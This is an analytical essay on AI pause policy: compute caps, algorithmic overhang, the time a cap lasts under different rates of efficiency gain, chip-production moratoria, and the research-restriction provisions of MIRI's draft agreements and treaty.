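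### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

By itself, a compute cap would hardly affect research that depends on many small experiments, because it limits the size of each run but not the number of runs. Most of a leading company's research compute goes into experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. A company with 100,000 H100s, running at the speed MIRI assumes, could complete more than 800 runs of 10^22 FLOP a day.

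A limit on the number of chips would reduce the total amount of experimentation. Its effect on progress would depend on whether a laboratory could compensate by employing more researchers, or by having them plan their experiments more carefully. Economists often describe this trade-off with a formula of the form

*R* = [*θL*^ρ + (1 − *θ*)*E*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where *R* is research output, *L* is labour, *E* here is the compute used for experiments and *θ* is the weight given to labour. The ease of replacing one input with the other, called the elasticity of substitution, is 1/(1 − ρ). If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory that loses chips can maintain its output by adding enough labour. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour eventually achieves very little because there is not enough compute to test its ideas.

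Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic version indicates that labour and compute are substitutes, but their "frontier experiments" version, which accounts for the growing size of the most advanced models, indicates that they are complements. The answer therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

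Whitfill and Wu asked whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips, which also matters for compute limits. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds that the answer depends on how experiments scale, and calls the evidence unclear. Barnett's finding that newer methods took more compute is consistent with the view that experiments must grow, but equally consistent with researchers using the chips they had.

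Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could settle the question by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Since this would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Even if experiments have to grow with the largest models, a cap on the size of training runs would not necessarily make compute a bottleneck for research. Under MIRI's ceiling, a company that kept all its chips could run far more experiments at the maximum permitted size than it can now run at frontier scale, provided inspectors approved them. Research on methods for models under the cap might become easier. To make experiments scarce, an agreement would have to limit the total compute available for research, for example by reducing the number of chips a company may use.

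## Would unused algorithms accumulate during a pause?

If researchers keep improving algorithms while compute is capped, developers could make a sudden leap in capability when the cap ends. This common objection to a temporary pause seems to give governments a reason to restrict research as well as computing power. But part of the improvement would show up gradually, because developers could use new methods in whatever training runs the cap still allowed.

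The argument that unused algorithms would accumulate assumes a cap on the size of training runs but no limits on research. Researchers would keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation, though they could apply them only in small runs. The large data centres would still exist, perhaps running older models for customers. When governments lifted the cap, developers could apply several years of improvements in full-sized runs at once. This reserve of improvements is called an "algorithmic overhang".

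AI Impacts' *Cruxes for Overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly raise capabilities if they wanted to and were free to do so. It can be measured in factors of ten of training compute. The effect of a pause depends largely on whether growth afterward resumes at its old rate or is fast enough to catch up with where it would have been without the pause.

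Chips could also accumulate during a pause. Forethought's *Plan A's Problem with Dry Tinder* criticises a July 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under this "Plan A", the United States and China would pause software progress from about 2030 but keep building data centres. Total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so developers would have far more hardware for a race if the deal collapsed. According to *AI 2027's Author Returns with a Plan to Change the Ending*, the planners would deal with this by destroying the chips added since the deal, using kill switches that the rival controls or by placing data centres in third countries. Governments have no comparable way to destroy an algorithm that thousands of people know.

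### The 2023 debate

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a hardware version of the overhang objection in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, her contribution to a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. She expected governments to pause software but not chip development, and assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years. It would then grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty, all available for training as soon as the pause ended. She considered sudden progress dangerous because it leaves people less time to see what a system is doing, work out a correction and apply it.

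Belrose thought that lifting a pause gradually would only partly help, because the hardware available for training would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. She also doubted that governments would keep to a careful schedule while countries outside the pause were catching up. In the comments on her essay, another contributor to the debate agreed that pausing temporarily and then removing all limits would make a rapid rise more likely, but said this was not the proposal.

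*Against "Argument from Overhang Risk"*, an essay written in August 2023 and published later, answers such arguments more fully. It points out that a pause gains time whenever dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended. It also argues that a pause would reduce demand for chips, research and new staff, so all of these would grow more slowly. Safety researchers would lose time to an overhang only if developers used it up faster than capabilities would have risen through the same range without a pause. The essay suggests that this rise would take perhaps a couple of years anyway, and describes it as doubtful that developers could use up a large overhang in a few months.

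Commenters replied that governments would probably cap only the largest training runs. One imagined a three-year pause in which computing power per dollar rose 64-fold and algorithms improved by the same factor, for a combined gain of 4,096 times. If companies also became willing to spend eight times as much, the total would exceed 32,000. The commenter's rate for algorithms, fourfold a year, is within the range of published estimates, but the commenter assumed that nothing would slow down during the pause. The author thought that a pause would slow everything, but conceded that a sharp rise would be less surprising if the pause held back only one input. A compute cap that leaves research free is close to that case, so the essay answers the general objection better than it answers the concern about an algorithmic overhang.

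### Five years of stored progress

If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year during a five-year cap, developers would need 243 (3^5) times less compute for the same capability by the end. If progress were half as fast on a logarithmic scale, efficiency would grow by a factor of about 1.7 (the square root of 3) each year, and developers would need about 16 (3^2.5) times less compute after five years.

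The slower case is plausible if progress depends on compute. Forethought estimates that research with compute held fixed would double efficiency every 13 months, a gain of about 25-fold over five years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute, and that ideas may become harder to find. If *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *E* is the compute for experiments, the rate of improvement depends on *E* and on *A*^(1−β), where a larger β means that new ideas become scarce sooner. If *E* is fixed, *A* initially improves at a rate of threefold a year, and β is set at 0.5 for illustration, the gain over five years is about 14-fold. However, a cap on the size of each run would not fix *E*.

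Only part of this gain would appear as a jump when the cap ended. Suppose the cap is MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and the largest runs before the pause used 10^26. If efficiency improved threefold a year, models trained under the cap would match the older ones after about 4.2 years and be slightly ahead by the fifth year. Lifting the cap would then let developers use 100 times more compute with methods already in use, producing a 100-fold jump. If the five-year gain were instead 16-fold, the capped models would still be behind the older ones, which people could go on running, so the jump beyond the best available model would be the full 16-fold. In this simple case, the jump equals the five-year gain or the factor of 100 between the two run sizes, whichever is smaller.

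| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Gain over five years | Jump when runs return to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | About 10× | About 10× |
| 1.7× (half of threefold on a logarithmic scale) | About 16× | About 16× |
| 3× | 243× | 100× |
| 10× | 100,000× | 100× |
| 60× | About 780 million× | 100× |

The last row uses 60 times a year, the top of the range of 3 to 60 that *The Closing Window* (2026) gives for past progress. That rate is unlikely to last five years, but the row shows how much the total depends on the yearly figure. The jump at the end of the pause depends on it much less. Above a certain rate of progress, permitted models become too capable during the pause, so the cap fails and the final jump grows no larger. Under a ban on all training, nobody could use the new methods until the ban ended, so the whole gain would accumulate until then.

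The length of the pause matters for the same reason. Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. Even at the slower rate, developers under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP would match the old 10^26 models after about 8.4 years. An algorithmic overhang is therefore mainly a danger of short pauses and very strict caps, while under a long pause with a looser cap, the greater problem is how capable the permitted models become.

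These figures also assume that the stock of chips available for one run stays the same. If it grew tenfold, the figures in the last column could rise to as much as 1,000-fold.

### Is a later jump worse than a steady rise?

A jump could still leave the world better prepared than no pause. One commenter on the 2023 essay estimated that compute for the largest runs had grown threefold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, "effective" compute grows ninefold a year, so a 243-fold gain equals 2.5 years of ordinary progress. Developers who reached that level right after a five-year pause would get there 2.5 years later than without a pause. With the 16-fold gain, the delay would be 3.75 years. If the hardware available for a run had also grown threefold a year during the pause, there would be no delay with the 243-fold gain.

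The value of the extra time depends on how people use it. Belrose expected safety research to stagnate during a pause because researchers would have no models stronger than GPT-4 to test their ideas on. She thought the largely theoretical work done before 2020 had achieved little. If an agreement capped compute but left research unrestricted, new models would keep appearing and would eventually surpass the old ones. That weakens her objection, but it also means the danger would keep growing.

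Faster AI progress may or may not be more dangerous in itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that stops for a year while its computing power keeps growing, then resumes and catches up. In the model, some risk comes from each month that a system of a given capability is in use, and some from each step to a more capable system. The model covers an 18-month period of rapid progress, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts.

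Even if safety research achieves nothing, a pause at the start of this period lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The developer waits while its system is fairly safe and afterwards spends less time at the more dangerous levels. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the probability, because the developer then waits with a more dangerous system.

Gan takes these magnitudes from a scenario and assumes that a step is equally risky however quickly a developer takes it. If risk rises more than proportionally with speed, catching up after a pause could do harm. The overhang objection depends on risk rising this way. The model covers growth in compute, but stored algorithms would also speed up the later stages. Belrose's point that faster change leaves less time for correction is a good reason to doubt Gan's assumption about speed, though nobody has measured the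 size of the effect.

### Methods that nobody has tried at scale

The example assumes that a gain found in small runs would be equally large in big ones. Some methods, such as filtering the training text, could do worse in big runs. Developers would need a series of intermediate runs to find such failures, which would spread out the jump. This offers less protection under MIRI's ceiling than under a very low limit, because a method that works at 10^24 FLOP only has to scale up by another factor of 100.

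Scale-dependent improvements, by contrast, would yield larger gains as compute increased. Suppose a new design had the same kind of advantage over the transformer as the transformer had over the older LSTM networks. The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured imply a gain proportional to *F*^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about *F*^0.39, where *F* is the compute used with the newer design. Using 100 times as much compute would make the gain about six times larger. If the whole 16-fold gain came from such a design, it would grow to more than 90-fold once developers returned to 10^26 FLOP.

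Under the extreme formula from Cunningham and colleagues, some research has no visible effect until the cap ends. In the earlier example, doubling training compute from 10 to 20 would raise capability from 100 to 400 if researchers had improved the algorithms from 10 to 20 during the cap, but only to 200 if they had not. Regulators who monitored only the permitted models would not have seen this difference in advance.

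Scale dependence makes an overhang harder to predict. Researchers under a cap may discover less, but their discoveries may be more useful once the cap is lifted. Existing statistics are of little help because Ho and colleagues had too few starting models across different levels of compute to test for scale dependence. The most direct way to find out would be to allow inspected trial runs above the cap before lifting it for everyone.

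### Ending the cap in steps

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Finke examines how an agreement much like MIRI's should end. Finke accepts that algorithms and data would improve under a compute limit, and envisions raising the limit in gradual steps, each dependent on a condition such as progress in safety research. A fixed end date would be easy to verify, but developers who expected it could prepare for a burst of activity, and governments might need further restrictions to prevent this.

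Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties cannot agree on them, they may extend the agreement for two years or terminate it. A country may also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

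None of the proposed conditions adjusts the limit for algorithmic progress during the agreement, though doing so would be straightforward in principle. After a 243-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, a run of about 4 × 10^23 FLOP could match what took 10^26 before the pause, so governments would have to treat a return to 10^26 as a large step forward. If they raised the limit threefold a year from 10^24 FLOP, it would reach 10^26 in 4.2 years. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would rise ninefold a year, about the ordinary pace in the earlier comparison. For effective compute to rise more slowly than that, governments would have to raise the limit by less each year.

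Gradual steps work only if the agreement lasts long enough to complete them. Ending the agreement after five years would release the stored gain all at once, and a member's withdrawal could do the same. Finke based the four-month notice period on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a large data centre, so that members would have time to stay ahead of it. But a member that withdraws may already have the chips. At the speed MIRI assumes, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. Past treaties give some reason to plan for an abrupt exit. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

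### Would restricting research remove the overhang?

If everyone obeyed a ban on efficiency research, few new algorithms would accumulate. But developers might discover the delayed improvements quickly after the ban ended, especially if they had more hardware. *An Illustrative Model of Backfire Risks from Pausing AI Research* treats investment, hardware and software as three separate overhangs and claims that one can shrink only if the others grow. In its scenario of early advanced AI, pausing software progress can greatly increase the maximum speed of a later takeoff, partly because developers could run more AI researchers from the start. This is a serious objection to restricting algorithms while the number of chips grows, as in Plan A, but a weaker objection to an agreement that also stops that growth.

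A ban could also leave one government with algorithms that nobody else has. Suppose that open research stopped but one government continued in secret, tripling efficiency every two years instead of every year. After five years, its algorithms would be 16 times as efficient. On 16 undeclared H100s, a run equivalent to 10^24 FLOP today would take it about seven weeks instead of two years. The overhang would be smaller than the 243-fold gain from open research, but it would give the cheating government an advantage well before the agreement ended.

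*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows why accumulated algorithms could undermine cooperation. In its example, a country six months behind a paused leader would initially need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years of the pause, it would need only 5.7 months, because its compute keeps growing. Once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, at month 18.9 of the pause, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. The numbers are illustrative, but secret algorithms would also shorten the catch-up time. Plan A is meant to avoid the problem by making research transparent, so that a covert project would fall behind the open ones, but a research ban would remove that open competition.

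Some work would probably move into neighbouring fields. Commenters on the 2023 essay expected a cap on large runs to push researchers towards building more capable systems around existing models, and one thought that brain research might yield a better design and would be impossible to stop. Belrose predicted that laboratories operating legally would exploit the definition of a restricted model, for example by using fewer weights more efficiently. These predictions are untested, since nobody has observed a pause of this kind. They suggest that a narrow ban would reduce the overhang by less than the amount of research it stopped would imply, because some of the researchers would look for similar gains elsewhere.

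## Could a compute limit last without research restrictions?

If algorithms improve at typically estimated rates, a compute cap without research restrictions would work for a few years. It could work for a decade or more if progress were slow, or if dangerous AI needed vastly more computation than the cap allows. MIRI wants to restrict research because nobody can count on either condition. Other researchers think governments could gain much of the extra time by controlling the supply of chips.

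### How long a fixed cap lasts

Let *D* be the training compute that some dangerous capability would take with today's methods, *K* the cap, and *g* the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed each year. After *t* years, the capability takes *D*/*g*^*t* FLOP. Developers can reach it lawfully once this has fallen to *K*. If that happens after *T* years, then *g*^*T* = *D*/*K*, and taking logarithms gives

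*T* = ln(*D*/*K*) / ln(*g*)

Suppose that *D* is 10^26 FLOP and *K* is MIRI's ceiling of 10^24. The ratio is 100, and its natural logarithm is 4.6. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, ln(*g*) is 1.1 and the cap lasts 4.2 years. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Yearly gain from better methods | Cap lasts if *D* = 10^25 | If *D* = 10^26 | If *D* = 10^27 | If *D* = 10^28 |
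|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 5.7 years | 11.4 years | 17.0 years | 22.7 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 5.1 years |
| 60× | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |

The yearly gains span the published estimates, but the values of *D* are assumptions. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and they give this as a reason for a low cap. *D* also differs from one danger to another. A model that helps someone carry out a cyberattack may take much less compute to train than one that could escape human control. If developers can already produce a dangerous capability with less than 10^24 FLOP, the cap does not protect against it.

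The pace of progress matters more than the level of the cap. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, setting the cap ten times lower adds only 2.1 years. Halving the pace on a logarithmic scale doubles *T*, whatever the ratio of *D* to *K*. If that ratio is 100, a cap can last ten years only if the compute needed falls by a factor of no more than 1.58 a year, about the rate Patel and Han measured in very small models. For the cap to last twenty years, the factor would have to be no more than 1.26, which is lower than every central estimate of past progress.

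The formula assumes that efficiency improves at a constant pace, but a cap would probably slow it. Forethought roughly estimates that efficiency would double every 13 months if compute were held fixed, which would stretch the 4.2 years to 7.2. However, that estimate assumes a much lower level of compute than MIRI's ceiling. The pace could also rise. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the last fifth of the way to dangerous capabilities will go faster than the fifth before it, because existing models already speed up work on their successors. If so, a cap set close to dangerous capabilities would leave even less time than the formula implies.

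Developers might also get around the cap without a new training method, by using more compute at inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if the model reasons at length or makes many attempts. That would use up the whole ratio of 100 at once, so *T* would be zero. None of the legal thresholds the paper surveys attaches any duty to inference. But every use of the model would then take more compute. As *The Closing Window* notes, dangerous amounts of inference may be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

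### Why MIRI would restrict research

Scher and colleagues call research restrictions controversial and "normally a bad idea", but they think a compute limit would fail without them. They describe three ways this could happen.

One threat to a compute limit is steady progress in algorithms. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls by two-thirds each year, so does the size of the smallest cluster that inspectors have to monitor. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to produce that capability.

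Progress can also come in leaps. The transformer, with its estimated 7.2-fold gain, would have shortened the time a cap could last at the threefold rate from 4.2 years to 2.4. Scher and colleagues give the example of a future method that makes much better use of inference or of further training. They are especially concerned about leaps because these could come with little warning, whereas steady progress would give officials time to notice that the agreement was becoming unstable.

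Finally, someone might build powerful AI without deep learning. Scher and colleagues expect other approaches to need far less computation, so a compute limit could not contain them.

Barnett, also at MIRI, makes a stronger claim about timing in *The Closing Window* (August 2026), which concludes that governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. This is too pessimistic if *D* is 100 times *K*, because the cap would then last more than a year even at the 60-fold rate. The claim is more plausible if governments freeze development close to the dangerous level. If *D* is only twice *K*, a cap would last about 7.6 months at the threefold rate and two months at the 60-fold rate. Many governments would want to set the cap as high as they thought safe, to keep the benefits of advanced models, and they could easily misjudge the level.

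Barnett also considers which failures governments could later reverse, and rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse because people won't forget the methods they have learned. This is a reason to restrict research early, before anyone can tell how long the cap will remain effective. A government that waited for evidence of danger could still lower the cap, but it could not withdraw the methods that had made the cap too high.

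A research ban could be useful even if it only slowed progress. If it cut the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, a cap that would have lasted 4.2 years would last 11.4. Opponents who cite evasion would therefore have to show that the ban would slow progress too little to justify its drawbacks.

### Could human-level AI need very little compute?

The possibility of a completely different method is the hardest to assess. The researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that human-level AI may need little compute. If he is right, the calculations above leave out the main danger, because someone could develop such a method without waiting for current ones to improve.

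The human brain is the obvious reason to take this seriously. It runs on about 20 watts, a small fraction of the power that one AI chip draws. If it does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed MIRI assumes for one H100, it would do about 10^24 operations over 30 years, the same as MIRI's ceiling for a training run. The 16 H100s that the draft leaves undeclared could do that much computation in about two years. The figure for the brain's speed is only a guess, and estimates differ by factors of thousands.

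The comparison with the brain could be misleading. Evolution shaped the structure of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, and a developer would have to find an equivalent, perhaps through an enormous number of experiments. The brain's efficiency proves that a physical system can learn this way, but it doesn't show how to build one. Recent progress in language models has also mostly moved away from this kind of efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gains up to 2023 to methods that work best in large training runs. *The Closing Window* therefore treats a dramatically more efficient approach as speculative, at the far end of a range that begins with ordinary algorithmic progress.

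If such a method is within reach, a compute limit would not stop it, and research restrictions might be the only defence. But they would have to cover work that may look nothing like current AI research. MIRI's restrictions would start with parts of machine learning and could later expand to other approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Regulators would first have to recognise such an approach, and they might do so too late if it needed so little hardware. The argument from low-compute methods is therefore stronger as a criticism of compute limits than as a case for MIRI's narrow research ban.

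### Lowering the cap each year

Governments could leave research unrestricted and lower the cap as methods improved. If they divided *K* by *g* every year, the ratio of *D* to *K* would stop falling and, in theory, the cap would last indefinitely. Lawful developers would lose little, because better methods would let them build equally capable models with less compute.

The first difficulty is knowing how fast to lower the cap, since published estimates of *g* differ widely. If a regulator assumed threefold annual progress when the true rate was sixfold, the gap would halve each year, and a 100-fold gap would close in 6.6 years. Regulators could lower the cap faster as a precaution, but this would take away capabilities that people were already using safely.

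A falling cap also applies to more and more small runs. A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell threefold a year would reach 10^22 after 4.2 years. Below that level, inspectors would have to monitor machines that MIRI's draft does not cover.

The limit on undeclared hardware, 16 H100s in MIRI's draft, would have to shrink at the same rate. If a gaming card has a tenth of an H100's capacity, a round figure chosen for illustration, the limit would reach consumer hardware within these times:

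| Yearly gain from better methods | Limit falls to one H100 | Limit falls to one gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 6.8 years | 12.5 years |
| 3× | 2.5 years | 4.6 years |
| 6× | 1.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 60× | 0.7 years | 1.2 years |

When the limit reached a single card, that card would still take about two years to complete a run at the cap then in force. But one person could own several cards, and people might learn to train a model across many small clusters connected by the internet. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or having internet providers look for the traffic that such training produces. Barnett concedes that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

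Control over chip production would weaken too. Factories for frontier AI chips are now too large and complex to build in secret. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) warns that, as the threshold falls, simpler factories would be enough, and these could be built secretly. Governments could delay this by tracking chip-making equipment as well as chips. *Is a pause enforceable*, a post announcing the paper, raises the possibility that every policy has a breakdown point, below which training runs are too small to police.

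A compute limit would probably stop working once people could train dangerous models on consumer hardware. Barnett expects compute governance to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they consider such monitoring morally undesirable anyway.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) compare how ready various measures are for use. They rate monitoring or restricting consumer computing as "low", meaning that it lacks even working prototypes, and a defined ban on algorithmic research as "medium", meaning that it would take significant effort. These are preliminary judgements from people who favour such a ban. If the cap kept falling, governments would eventually have to choose between surveillance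 of everyone with a good computer and a research ban, which would burden the thousands or tens of thousands of people who, in MIRI's estimate, can contribute to this research.

### Stopping the production of chips

The strongest suggestion that governments could do without research restrictions also comes from MIRI. Barnett and colleagues outline a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide halt to making new AI chips. They argue that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet, and that rivals could easily check whether the few dozen advanced factories had stopped. They think restrictions on algorithmic research would help but "may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades".

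The same paper includes a research ban in another plan, "Last-minute Wake-up", in which governments act only after AI has become very advanced and done substantial harm. By then, small improvements in methods might be enough to produce something worse. The moratorium would have to come much earlier, and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that its value depends on how soon governments adopt it.

By itself, the moratorium would leave all existing chips in use. At the speed MIRI assumes, a developer with a tenth of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents could carry out a run of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in six months, more than 20,000 times MIRI's cap. If methods improved 1.5-fold a year, the moratorium could prevent dangerous AI for twenty years only if building it with today's methods took about 3,300 times more compute than that run. If methods improved threefold a year, it would have to take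 3.5 billion times more. The claim about decades is therefore plausible only if algorithmic progress is slow or dangerous AI requires vastly more compute than such a run. A moratorium could slow progress by limiting experiments, but researchers would still have every chip they have now.

Stopping chip production would still gain some time, because more chips help a secret project as much as better methods do. In Gan's model, total compute doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year. If a secret project's chips grew that fast while its methods improved threefold a year, it could make up a 100-fold shortfall in 1.9 years. With no new chips and the same improvement in methods, it would need 4.2 years.

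*We need a hardware moratorium now*, an essay on LessWrong, argues for controls on chip production on the grounds that governments cannot contain ideas, papers and code, and that data centres are easier to hide than chip factories. These are good reasons to control chips, but they do not show that doing so would be enough, since uncontained ideas would continue to make existing chips more useful.

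### A "hardwired pause"

A more detailed plan would remove the existing training chips as well. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities and other institutions in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but lack some of the operations that training requires. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday explain in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that some of these chips could have the design and weights of one approved model built into the circuits. Such chips already exist, but they sell poorly because developers replace their models often. A pause in training would make them a better investment.

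Governments would phase out the older training chips as replacements arrived. In the meantime, they would have to find and register nearly all the older chips and check that owners were not using them for training. The plan assumes that both the United States and China want a pause if each can verify the other's compliance.

Eichengreen and colleagues expect the pause could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Holliday says "maybe 10 years". His co-author Fithian bases much of the case on how much cheating would be necessary. He says OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship model, on more than 100,000 chips for probably four to six months. A country could hardly pretend for that long that so many chips were doing something else.

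With better training methods, a violator would have fewer chips to hide. A run like Astra's would take about 1,700 chips for the same length of time after ten years of 1.5-fold annual progress, and two after ten years of threefold progress. In their opinion piece, which Mint published in English, Eichengreen and colleagues accept that hiding a violation could become easier as training becomes more efficient, and that a small model trained on one computer may be impossible to detect. Their estimate of a decade is reasonable at the slower rate, especially since most of the old training chips would be gone by then. At the threefold rate, it would depend on controlling very small numbers of chips.

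The plan would probably also reduce the rate itself. To test new training methods, researchers need chips that can train models, and a hardwired pause would make these scarce. Eichengreen and colleagues suggest international "scientific preserves" where researchers could use such chips for declared and transparent work. The pause would thus restrict a good deal of research without forbidding any topic. MIRI's compute cap would restrict research less, since companies could still carry out many smaller runs.

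A simpler rule could have a similar effect for a short time. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. Researchers could still think about any idea, but they would have no company chips to test it on. The AI Futures Project regards this as a stopgap until better measures allow training to resume.

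Neither approach would end research that needs little hardware. According to Barnett's catalogue of past methods, researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s, and gaming cards or forgotten training chips could supply much of that computing power. Developers could also use inference-only chips to improve what existing models can do by running them for longer.

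Proposals for a much longer halt usually also limit how people develop AI. In 2023, Miotti proposed a treaty built on a compute cap. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and others that Barnett and colleagues summarise, aims to prevent superintelligence for two decades by combining licences based on compute thresholds with prohibitions on dangerous capabilities, such as AI that improves itself. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP would last that long only if dangerous AI took more than 10^33 FLOP to train with today's methods, millions of times more than the largest runs so far.

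## What research restrictions have been proposed?

The most detailed proposal comes from MIRI, which has published two versions of an agreement that would ban some AI research and put other research under supervision. The two versions ban much the same research but differ in which governments decide exactly what is banned. Other plans mainly restrict AI systems that do research, large training runs or chips.

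### Controlled and prohibited research

Article VIII of MIRI's November 2025 draft agreement covers research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, into training that could take place outside monitored data centres, and into better AI chips. A Research Controls division within the agreement's technical body would sort this research into two classes. "Controlled" research could continue, but the host government would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Each government would have to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing "prohibited" research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted if it does not make AI more capable in general.

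The draft does not assign topics to the two classes, but Scher and colleagues write in their notes that the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable. If the division took that view, most efficiency research would be prohibited, and the controlled class would mainly contain borderline work.

The draft would also bar governments from assisting or sharing prohibited research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, supplying controlled tools or chips for it, or helping researchers collaborate. The list is long because a company could otherwise divide a project among several countries so that none of them hosted all of it. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop its part of the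 work.

The technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China so that each can check compliance for itself. Both governments would therefore see the work of any company doing controlled research. That would make it harder for either country to build up a secret lead, but it could also spread the methods that the agreement is meant to contain. Scher and colleagues accept leaks of sensitive information as a risk of their plan.

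The agreement binds governments, and each government would have to pass its own laws to penalise researchers. A government that broke the rules could face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes by other members. Such attacks require credible evidence of activity aimed at superintelligence. The draft presumes this aim for unauthorised training above the compute limits, but not for research, so a country that accused another of prohibited research alone would also have to show that the research had this aim.

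### Who can change the classification

Any researcher, organisation or member government may ask the Research Controls division to clarify or change the boundary between the two classes. Every member country has a representative in the division. An Executive Council has final authority, and at first its only members are the United States and China. Either can veto a decision of the technical body, and both must agree to the council's own decisions. The council may invite other countries to its debates, but they have no vote.

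If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, may change the boundaries of restricted research immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

Suppose a laboratory doing controlled research finds a way to train large models over ordinary internet connections. The Director-General could prohibit further work on the method the same day. If the United States then wanted to keep the prohibition and China did not, the work would become controlled research again after thirty days. By then the laboratory's rivals might know about the method, since both governments would have had access to the research.

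Domestic law could slow the process, because a researcher commits an offence only if her own country's law makes the work illegal. If that law automatically adopted the division's latest list, an emergency change would bind her at once. If the legislature had to vote on each change, the thirty days could easily run out before the vote.

Scher and colleagues say that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it. But the requirement also lets either country block a permanent tightening, which is a serious drawback when the technology keeps changing. They expect that some progress can't be effectively stopped, and they want the technical body to test newly trained models to see whether the limits need revising. If those tests showed that a permitted line of research was making models much more capable, one government could still keep it legal.

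### The treaty published with the book

MIRI's earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same two classes of research, though it calls the stricter one "banned", and the same rules against funding, teaching and publishing. The Director-General has the same thirty-day emergency power, but the institutions that supervise the Director-General are very different.

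The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency. All member countries would meet at least once a year, with one vote each. They would elect ten of the fifteen members of the Executive Council, and the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council would hold the other seats. If the Director-General wanted to extend an emergency change, the council would have 24 hours to reach consensus, after which a majority of the members present and voting would decide. The quorum is ten, so six votes could be enough, and a majority could overrule both the United States and China.

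| Question | Treaty published with the book | MIRI's November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council? | Five permanent Security Council members and ten elected countries | The United States and China, with others possibly joining later |
| What keeps an emergency change in force after 30 days? | A majority vote | Approval by both countries |
| Who approves an inspection of a suspected site? | A majority of the council | Both countries |
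| How does a run of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP gain approval? | Automatically after 30 days, unless the agency refuses or asks for more time | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Which techniques may such a run use? | No list of approved techniques | Only those on the approved list |

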